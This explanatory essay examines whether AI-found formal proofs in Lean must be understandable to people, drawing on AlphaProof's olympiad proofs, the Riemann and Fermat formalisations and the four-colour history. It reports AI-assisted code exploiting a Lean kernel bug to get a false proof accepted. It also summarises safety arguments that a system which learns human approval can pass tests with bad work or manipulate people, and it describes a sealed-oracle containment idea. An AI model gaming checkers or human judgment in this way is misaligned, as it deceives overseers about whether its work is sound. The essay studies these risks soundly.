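# Whether machine-found mathematical proofs must be understandable to people

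## Formal proofs and the idea of an AI that knows nothing about people

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, skip the steps a trained reader can fill in, and rely on one another to catch mistakes. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language so precise that a computer program can check each one without understanding the subject.

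For decades people wrote formal proofs slowly, by hand, and mostly for theorems that already had ordinary proofs. AI systems now write them too, sometimes for theorems that had no proof before. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, with no paper for people to read. It is correct, but mathematicians are still working out its ideas, and they disagree about whether a proof in that state is finished. Another disagreement, which extends to AI safety, is whether a machine could make such proofs understandable without first learning something about the people who read them.

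### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, which now contains more than 200,000 theorems and the definitions they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how each addition makes the next proof easier, because mathematicians can use it without proving it again.

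Here is a complete theorem in Lean. It states that any whole number added to itself gives an even number.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exists n
  omega
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is some k such that n + n = 2 × k. The name `double_is_even` is only a label. The proof starts after the word `by`, and each of the next two lines is a tactic, a command that carries out one step. The tactic `exists n` chooses n as k, which leaves the goal n + n = 2 × n. The tactic `omega` then proves that goal by running a general procedure for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers. The procedure may go through many small steps that the reader doesn't see.

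Nobody has to trust the tactics, because a small program called the kernel checks what they produce. As the tactics run, they assemble a proof term, a single expression in Lean's core logical language with every step spelled out, and Lean passes this term to the kernel, which accepts or rejects it. If the statement had ended in `2 * k + 1`, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error. Even if a faulty tactic had produced a bogus term, the kernel would have rejected it. Computer scientists call this division of labour the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that the search for a proof can be as complicated and error-prone as one likes, since belief in the result depends only on the checker. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and run it on an exported copy of a proof.

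This suits AI systems well, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a model found it by wild guessing or a careful professor wrote it.

### What a passing check guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and from the definitions in its statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice familiar from ordinary mathematics. A one-line command prints the axioms a theorem depends on, including any extra axioms an author has added and any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

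The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open claim about what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one. The code, produced with AI assistance, exploited a missing check that allowed a proof of a contradiction, as de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the code because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

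By October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so its checking rules cannot allow a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that faults in the compiler could still undermine this guarantee, so the developers also ship a version in a different programming language. A false theorem would now have to pass several separate programs. Some doubt remains, but far less than for a long proof that two or three human referees have read.

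Much more can go wrong with the statement. Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean compiles this without an error. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

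A mathematician who knows Lean would notice that slip at once, but other statements are harder to inspect. An AI recently generated a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups in the catalogue. Sometimes the formal statement plainly differs from the paper's theorem. When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

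Buzzard therefore proposes four questions for any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Lean's developers have a tool for the later questions. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement, without a proof, in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends the tool for any proof that might be deceptive, including every AI-generated proof that no one has reviewed.

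A passing check also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying the code is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a proof with the correct factorization, which compiled even though the original argument was wrong. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For instance, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but referees need to check the written proof separately.

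A formal check also doesn't show why a theorem holds or whether anyone should care about it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Checked, legible and understood

Arguments about machine proofs often don't distinguish between a proof being checked, legible, and understood. A proof is checked once a kernel has accepted it. It is legible if a trained reader can follow its steps and main ideas in a reasonable time. A community understands it when enough mathematicians can explain it to each other, teach it, and use its ideas on other problems. The proof of the small theorem about even numbers meets all three standards, but proofs of large results often do not.

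Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before a computer checked it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, but specialists could read it, and number theorists have built on it ever since. The first end-to-end computer-checked proof came only in 2026, after Claude had worked on it for 11 days, as Anthropic reported in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal check came first. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release and left the explanation to others, while a draft guide that Rubinstein (2026) posted under *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

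In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results of that week by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a theorem about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, which had a paper that people could read. A new Navier–Stokes result came second. It had a clear overall strategy and a technically readable paper that still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. All three results had Lean code, so the ranking depends on something that Lean does not check.

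In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. The two used to go together because no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first seeing some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems have removed that constraint. De Toffoli and Duede are equally concerned about the opposite failure. In the 1970s and 80s, William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces conveyed a major insight but left proofs incomplete, and two critics later complained that it had become an obstacle for others. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

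Their notion of intelligibility covers both legibility and community understanding, which are worth separating because a text can be readable without anyone having read it. As Tao noted in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has offered to vouch for many of them. Tao describes five stages: a proof is generated, verified and communicated, then other mathematicians digest it, and finally it enters the standard theory of its field. A machine could conceivably handle the first three by itself. Other mathematicians must do the digesting themselves, which takes time, and Tao doubts that authors and their tools can do more than encourage it. So if a proof-writing system needs knowledge of people at all, it should first need it at the third stage, where it writes for a reader.

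### Capable systems without human models

Some AI safety researchers had their own reason to care about that need. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked whether a highly capable system had to know anything about people. They noted that much safety research has a system learn what people value from evidence such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and that other designs model or imitate further aspects of human thinking. They called all of these "human models". One of their examples is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The definition is broad enough to include a system's picture of what readers of proofs already know or tend to find convincing.

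They worried mainly about testing. People judge a system's work partly by whether it looks good to them, and a system that has learned what looks good can pass such a test with bad work. Good-looking work is therefore stronger evidence of quality when it comes from a system that knows only its subject. They also feared that a malfunctioning system could more easily manipulate people if it understood human psychology well.

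Theorem proving seemed a natural task for an AI without human models. Most useful work needs human judgment at some point. For example, people have to decide whether a city's transit plan is good, and a system trained on their decisions also learns about them. A kernel can check a formal proof without human involvement, as often as training requires. Kumar and Garrabrant gave theorem proving as an example of a complex task that can be specified without reference to people. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved olympiad problems in 2024, trained in much this way, using Lean to check its proofs. The separation from people is never complete, because people choose the theorems and wrote most of Mathlib. Kumar and Garrabrant also pointed out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

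Safety researchers had also imagined an extreme version, in which a sealed machine outputs proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reduces each proof to a single bit, yes or no, and the operators then destroy the verifier. The standard reply was that this might well be safe, but it was hard to see what anyone would do with the bit. Kumar and Garrabrant raised a milder form of the same problem when they asked how people could use a system that has mastered theorem proving, but knows nothing of human values, to create a better future.

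A proof-checking kernel can be used to reward a system for finding proofs without teaching it anything about mathematicians. But the kernel can't measure whether a number theorist could follow a proof and use its idea in her own work. Training a machine to produce proofs like that requires another method, perhaps using human judgments of clarity or some property of proofs that a program can measure. If mathematics has to be understood to be useful, the system may need a model of people after all.

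## What readers found in AlphaProof's olympiad proofs

On July 25, 2024, Google DeepMind released three proofs that AlphaProof had found for problems at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Lean's kernel had accepted all three, and two former olympiad gold medallists gave them full marks. Within hours, Lean experts were reading the code line by line. They admired the mathematics but found much of the writing baffling. The proofs only had to pass the kernel's check, so they are an early sign of how a machine writes proofs when people don't need to understand them.

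### How AlphaProof searched and learned

DeepMind published AlphaProof's full method in November 2025 in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position is Lean's current state, meaning the facts available so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, written as a line of text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new state. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

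A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in the state and produces a few tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. A search program tries these tactics in Lean and runs the network again on the resulting states, building a tree of partial proofs. It mostly explores the branches that look closest to the end. When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller ones, all of them need a proof, and the search starts with the one that looks hardest.

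DeepMind took this design from AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to prove. DeepMind collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate each into Lean many times. This autoformalization produced about 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslations; on a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60 percent right. These errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

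AlphaProof then trained by reinforcement learning in a loop. It picked a statement and randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove it. If Lean accepted the result, the system added its steps to the training data, and the network learned to suggest similar tactics in similar states. Failed attempts were discarded. Over time, the network solved more problems and needed less search for each.

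For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training on the problem itself. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results, and variants of earlier variants. AlphaProof then ran its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem. On 258 past olympiad problems, it solved 43.7 percent with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3 percent with 500 chip-days of this extra training.

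### How far "human-free" fits

No one rated AlphaProof's proofs for clarity during its training. In that respect the system comes close to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, but its data fits their idea less well.

Before any reinforcement learning, the developers trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, going over the whole collection roughly 50 times. They removed all Lean code from this material to keep out formal proofs of the problems they would later use as tests. They then introduced Lean through 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a human author had used there. The network learned from these pairs to imitate expert tactics, and it began learning from the lengths of Mathlib's proofs to estimate how many steps a proof should take.

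Hubert and colleagues also kept Mathlib in the later training data. They drew 10 percent of every batch from the human-written pairs and the other 90 percent from AlphaProof's own proofs. With 4,096 pairs in a batch and a million training steps, each human-written pair appeared more than 1,300 times on average.

People also contributed to the rest of the system. They wrote the million original problems, and experts translated about 2,500 of them into Lean by hand to train the translator. Another 791 examples showed Gemini how to write useful variants, following the advice mathematicians give students to simplify a problem or look for an analogy.

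"Human-free" describes AlphaProof's reward much better than its data. The reward did not depend on what a reader finds hard or convincing, but the network had trained on a great deal of text that mathematicians wrote for one another. It could have learned something about readers from that text, and its first tactics were copies of human ones.

### The 2024 olympiad

The olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the problems came out, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Translating one of these, about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, took them more than a day.

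AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems: 1, 2 and 6. Each took two to three days of the extra training on variants. Only five of the 609 human contestants fully solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

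Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, and Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, judged the solutions. In a comment for Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Gowers said it was very impressive that the program could find such a "non-obvious construction", and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. In a post quoted in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024), he also pointed out that the students, who had nine hours for all six problems, would have scored higher with as much time per problem as the program had.

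All three problems that AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini supplied 500 guesses at the answer to each. AlphaProof then eliminated wrong guesses. In ten-minute searches, it disproved 99 percent of the guesses for problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, but only 7 percent for problem 6.

### An induction on the number 12

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only such pair is a = b = 1.

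A short proof uses the number ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 = 7, and the two numbers are 2^n + 3 and 3^n + 2. For n = 5 they are 35 and 245, which are both divisible by 7. The remainders of powers of 2 and 3 when divided by 7 repeat every six steps, so 7 also divides both numbers at n = 11, 17, 23 and so on. If the greatest common divisor eventually became constant, it would therefore have to be a multiple of 7. But for n = 6 the numbers are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. This also repeats every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

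The same thing happens for other pairs. For some arbitrarily large n, ab + 1 divides both numbers, and for other arbitrarily large n, the numbers leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a when divided by ab + 1. The divisor can therefore become constant only if ab + 1 divides both 1 + b and 1 + a. Since ab + 1 is at least as large as either, a and b must both be 1.

AlphaProof's proof rests on the same idea, though the idea takes work to find in the Lean code. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay in the newsletter Lemmata from before the 2025 olympiad, matches the proof to the official solution its author considers nicest.

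Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, announced the result on the Lean community's chat server in a thread titled *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). An hour later, the mathematician Floris van Doorn replied that the proofs were "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". He had read only a few lines of each and was already stuck on problem 2, where the proof starts an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`, before introducing any variables.

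Induction proves a claim about every natural number in two parts. The base case proves the claim for 0, and the induction step shows that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. This makes sense when the claim is about a number that can vary, but Lean also allows induction on the fixed number 12 and produces both cases. Because 12 does not appear in problem 2, the base case is problem 2 itself, and the induction step is problem 2 with the added assumption that problem 2 is true.

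AlphaProof does all the real work in the base case. In the induction step the goal is already among the assumptions, and Lean has a tactic called `assumption` for exactly this situation. AlphaProof instead used `congr 26`, which breaks an equation into matching parts, down to a depth of 26. Here is the same detour added to the small theorem about even numbers:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
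  induction (10) + 2
  · exists n
    omega
  · assumption
```

The dots mark the two cases. The first contains the whole original proof, and the second contributes nothing. A reader spots the trick quickly in a theorem this small, but in problem 2 the trick comes first, when the reader has no way of knowing whether the 12 will matter later.

The order of the argument is also odd. AlphaProof first proves that if ab + 1 divides the eventual common divisor, then a = b = 1, and only then proves that ab + 1 does divide it. Kevin Lacker, another participant in the thread, offered a plausible explanation. The proofs make heavy use of `suffices`, a tactic that replaces the current goal with another one that would be enough to prove it. A person who found a proof backwards might rearrange it before showing it to anyone, but AlphaProof may leave the tactics in the order it found them.

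The proof also doesn't show how one might guess the answer. Oliver Tacmon raised this in a later thread that Wieser (2025) opened, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. Gemini had guessed the answer, and the Lean code starts from that answer.

### Stray symbols and heavy tactics

Van Doorn soon found another example, in which AlphaProof had written `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`, the function u applied to −a. The arrow normally converts a number from one type to another, but a already had the right type. The symbol `@` normally lets an author spell out details that Lean would otherwise fill in. Van Doorn noted that the first `@` does nothing here and the second "definitely doesn't do anything".

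The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' Nature paper contains more of AlphaProof's proofs, with plenty of odd notation. Several proofs use the word `and` as a variable name, and one writes the number 1 as `01`. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it makes them slow to read, because a reader has to work out whether each symbol matters.

Some proofs have the opposite problem and show too little. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad concerns four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof used just two tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which here gives that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This idea is recognizable, and a person could write the same line. It would then be enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is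 less than 1.

The second tactic calls `nlinarith` to prove everything that remains. This automatic procedure multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. AlphaProof gives it hints, including formulas for the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. The procedure succeeds, but the code doesn't show which combination it found or why these cubes should help. The mathematician Jireh Loreaux had noticed similar calls in the 2024 proofs and was impressed, calling one of them "quite a complicated step".

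The released olympiad proofs contained explanatory comments in plain English. Lacker asked whether the AI had written them, but Lean experts had added them. One of the experts explained that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise". Wieser mentioned in the later thread that DeepMind removed the comments when the proofs appeared in *Nature* the following year, so that each proof would fit on a page.

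Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the strange syntax showed that AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero playing against Lean than to Gemini learning from human proofs. Morrison found it exciting that this worked, but worried a little about whether mathematicians and future AI systems would be "mutually comprehensible". If anything, the training details published later strengthen the worry, because AlphaProof practised on human-written tactics throughout its training and still wrote proofs with this strange syntax.

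### Why the pointless steps survived

Lacker compared the proofs to the play of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Once AlphaGo was winning, it would make moves that looked completely random, because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. A proof with a few pointless steps is likewise as valid as one without them. If the kernel only has to accept the proof, a system doesn't need to leave such steps out.

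This guess turned out to be only partly right. Another participant immediately asked whether the training shouldn't reward shorter proofs. Hubert and colleagues later revealed that it did, by deducting one point for each tactic AlphaProof used. They describe the training of the 2024 version as similar, so the system that produced the olympiad proofs was probably also penalized for each step, but the penalty didn't cover most of what bothered the readers.

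When a proof splits into cases, only the longest case counts towards the penalty. The induction on 12 therefore added only one point, for the tactic that set it up. The useless `congr 26` added nothing, because it was in the shorter case. Symbols inside a tactic didn't count either, so the cluttered version of `u (-a)` was penalised no more than the clean one. A call to `nlinarith` that hides a page of algebra added one point, the same as a trivial step. If anything, this encourages a system to pack as much as it can into each tactic.

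AlphaProof had one rule that favoured tidier code. If two suggested tactics led to the same state, the search kept the one that scored better on a combination of text length and running time. But this helped only when the network also suggested the tidier version, and it made only six suggestions at a time.

The penalty for extra steps was also weak. It affected the estimates that steered the search, but with the settings in the supplement, one more step lowered a branch's score by only about 1 percent. The part of the network that suggested tactics learned to reproduce the steps of proofs that Lean had accepted, including any harmless oddities. The search stopped as soon as it found a complete proof, without looking for a neater one.

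Myers wondered whether AlphaProof had learned to insert the harmless nonsense to gain computing time, since language models sometimes do better when they produce filler text before an answer. The published design makes this unlikely, at least for whole steps. The network works only from Lean's current state and has no record of its earlier tactics, so a step that changes nothing gives it nothing new to use in the next step.

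### What tidying can fix

Several people in the thread expected the ugliness to be temporary. Andy Jiang suggested training a second network to improve finished proofs, which he didn't think would be as hard as finding them. Jason Rute agreed that cleaning up a correct proof should be much easier than making a new one, and thought existing language models could do it, since they are good at style. Jason Gross doubted this was true of every kind of improvement, and Rute replied that he had meant only making the code more idiomatic and understandable.

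They had a good case for problem 2. Within a month, David Renshaw had published a video walking through a heavily cleaned-up version of AlphaProof's proof. Without the induction and stray symbols, the proof is an argument that mathematicians already liked. Machines could not yet do this cleanup well, however. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports poor results from trying a language model on the code shortly before the next olympiad.

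The proof of Problem 6 is harder to make understandable. The problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to themselves such that, for every x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function, and the answer is 2.

A person would usually start by collecting general facts about f. Setting x and y to 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). A little more work shows that f never takes the same value twice, then that it takes every rational value, so it has an inverse. The question becomes one about the difference between f and its inverse. The remaining steps are difficult, but a reader knows by then what sort of function f is.

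As far as the essay's author could tell, AlphaProof proved no general facts of this kind. It assumed the answer was 2 and applied the two equations repeatedly, which produced a long list of separate cases, then worked through them all. The essay attributes this to a reward that depends only on the outcome. The penalty for extra steps would hardly have helped, because it counted only the longest branch, so fifty ten-step cases were penalized little more than one.

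DeepMind's experts added comments to this proof too, which make each case possible to follow. Cleaner code would help further, but a mathematician who wants to know why the answer is 2 would still learn only that the answer holds in every case.

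## The view that a checked proof is enough

On one view, a machine needs to produce only a checked proof, like AlphaProof's for problem 6. The machine's job is to settle what is true, and people who also want to understand the result can work on that themselves. This view is hard to defend for all of mathematics but fairly easy to defend for parts of it.

### Asking whether a lemma is true

Kim Morrison, who had worried about whether mathematicians and AI systems would understand each other, also made a case for using an AI that nobody understands. In the thread that Wieser opened in 2024, Morrison wrote that someone working on a large problem often notices a smaller statement that looks true and would probably help. Morrison imagined asking an "inhuman weird self-trained incomprehensible AI" to prove it, and said a "yes" would be very useful even if the proof were impossible to follow.

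Suppose a mathematician knows A and wants to prove C. She thinks of an intermediate statement B. She expects the step from B to C to be hard but hopes the step from A to B is manageable. Normally she has to prove that first step herself, and if she fails, she drops B and looks for a replacement. If a machine settles the first step overnight, she learns whether the hard step is worth starting.

Kevin Buzzard at first thought Morrison wanted the machine to come up with B. Morrison replied that the suggestion was the exact opposite. The mathematician supplies the idea and already knows what she would do with the answer, so she can use it without an explanation.

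Siddhartha Gadgil said that a machine could often show that A does not imply B, which would save a mathematician from pursuing a proof that relies on that implication. She learns much less if the machine finds nothing, since the implication could be false or just too hard for the machine to prove.

Luigi Massacci made the practical objection that Google can do far more computing in an hour than a mathematician with a laptop, and that a "yes" is of little use if it comes after the mathematician has retired. This was fair when AlphaProof needed two or three days for an olympiad problem, but prices have fallen quickly. The programming blog ImperialViolet reported in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that by July 2026 several language models could prove subtle properties of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

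Critics of the view accept part of this argument. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is not what makes a proof valuable, but they accept that merely knowing a theorem is true can help people prove other things.

### Software that depends on a theorem

Most people who depend on a theorem about software will never see its proof. According to ImperialViolet, once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters.

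One example is lean-zip, a library for compressing files. Morrison built it in Lean with Claude between February and April 2026, over about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns exactly the original, whereas tests can check only some files. Someone who uses lean-zip for backups relies on that guarantee and would gain nothing from following the proof.

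She also relies on code that the theorem does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. A Claude agent, which did not know the code was verified, ran it 105 million times on test inputs, many of them malformed. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere. The part that opens archives, which was unverified, crashed on a 156-byte file labelled as holding several exabytes of data. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. A request for an enormous block of memory could make the runtime reserve about 23 bytes and then write far more data into them.

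A more readable proof would not have exposed either bug, because the proof did not cover the code that contained them. The user does still need to read the theorem's statement carefully, because a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

In a larger project with the same aim, Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is working with the makers of the messaging app Signal to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it (Lean FRO, 2026). If they succeed, Signal's users will benefit from the theorems without knowing they exist.

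ImperialViolet mentions two cases in which the contents of a proof do matter. A badly constructed proof can exhaust the checker's memory, and programmers have to repair their proofs when the code changes. These repairs used to take a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. People who maintain a proof by hand have to understand it. They may not need to if a machine can write a new proof after every change, though nobody knows yet how well this works for large systems.

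### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians often rely on proofs they have not read. In a typical paper, the author cites theorems without having checked them, trusting that referees and specialists have. In two famous cases, mathematicians came to accept a theorem whose proof included calculations too long for anyone to check by hand.

Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken listed small arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with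 four colours if all smaller maps can. Since the supposed map is the smallest that needs five, it could also be coloured with four, so no such map exists.

Appel and Haken's original list for the four-colour theorem had 1,936 arrangements, which they cut to 1,482 for publication. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder arrangements by hand would take about five years. To show that the list was complete, they applied 487 rules by hand to about 10,000 cases. Appel's daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos.

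When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that August, a reporter expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the computer's role, and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts. One department head would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, so a decent proof might never appear. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

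William Thurston, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people believed it but also wanted to understand it. If he was right, the episode fits the view that understanding is a separate good. But some of the doubts were real. In 1994, Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to work through the proof and gave up after a week. They spent a year finding their own, which needed only 633 arrangements and 32 rules. They were most concerned about the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, so they used a computer for both parts. In 2004, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof based on theirs, with about 60,000 lines of code.

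Wilson thought this further checking finally answered the doubters, even though it gave no better explanation. When he wrote his history, every known proof needed a computer.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with computer calculations. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. They were strongly convinced that the approach was correct but could not certify every detail. The full proof was still published in 2006.

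Hales had meanwhile started a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. His team finished it in 2014 and published it in 2017. It has about half a million lines of code and took roughly 20 years of work. A laptop can check the main part in five hours, but the nearly one thousand inequalities behind it take about 5,000 processor-hours. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Formalizing a proof now takes much less human effort. The start-up Math, Inc. gave its AI system Gauss only the paper that solves the same problem in 24 dimensions, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

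If the aim is certainty, these cases strongly favour the machine, which finished a job that twelve experts could not. But in both cases specialists knew the strategy and left the details to the computer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a more recent proof in which a machine developed the strategy from a human programme. The proof is 166 pages long, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has read all of it. The essay predicts later proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime. The two older cases are weak evidence of how mathematicians would treat such proofs.

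### What a bare "yes" leaves out

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed this view since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. OpenAI's batch of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts prompted them to return to the subject. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they write that a proof only a machine can read transmits a single bit: verified or not verified. They consider its usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

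That is too strong, since lean-zip's users and Morrison's mathematician both benefit from the yes-or-no answer. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that the answer contains no method. The four-colour theorem guarantees that a colouring exists without giving a quick way to find one. Appel and Haken's proof led to a colouring procedure whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of countries, and the 1994 proof led to one whose running time grows with the square. For a map of 1,000 countries, at a million steps per second, this cuts the time from more than 11 days to one second. People could develop these procedures because they understood how the proofs worked.

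Sometimes it is enough to understand one statement inside a proof. The proof of the Kepler conjecture includes an inequality that limits how tightly balls can crowd around a central one. If all the balls have radius 1, a ball touching the central one counts as 1, and its count falls steadily to 0 as the distance between their centres grows from 2 to 2.52. The total is at most 12, however the balls are arranged. Hales and colleagues note that mathematicians have used this inequality to solve two other open problems. A mathematician can use it without following its proof, but first has to find it and see that it matters, which would be difficult in millions of lines of unexplained code.

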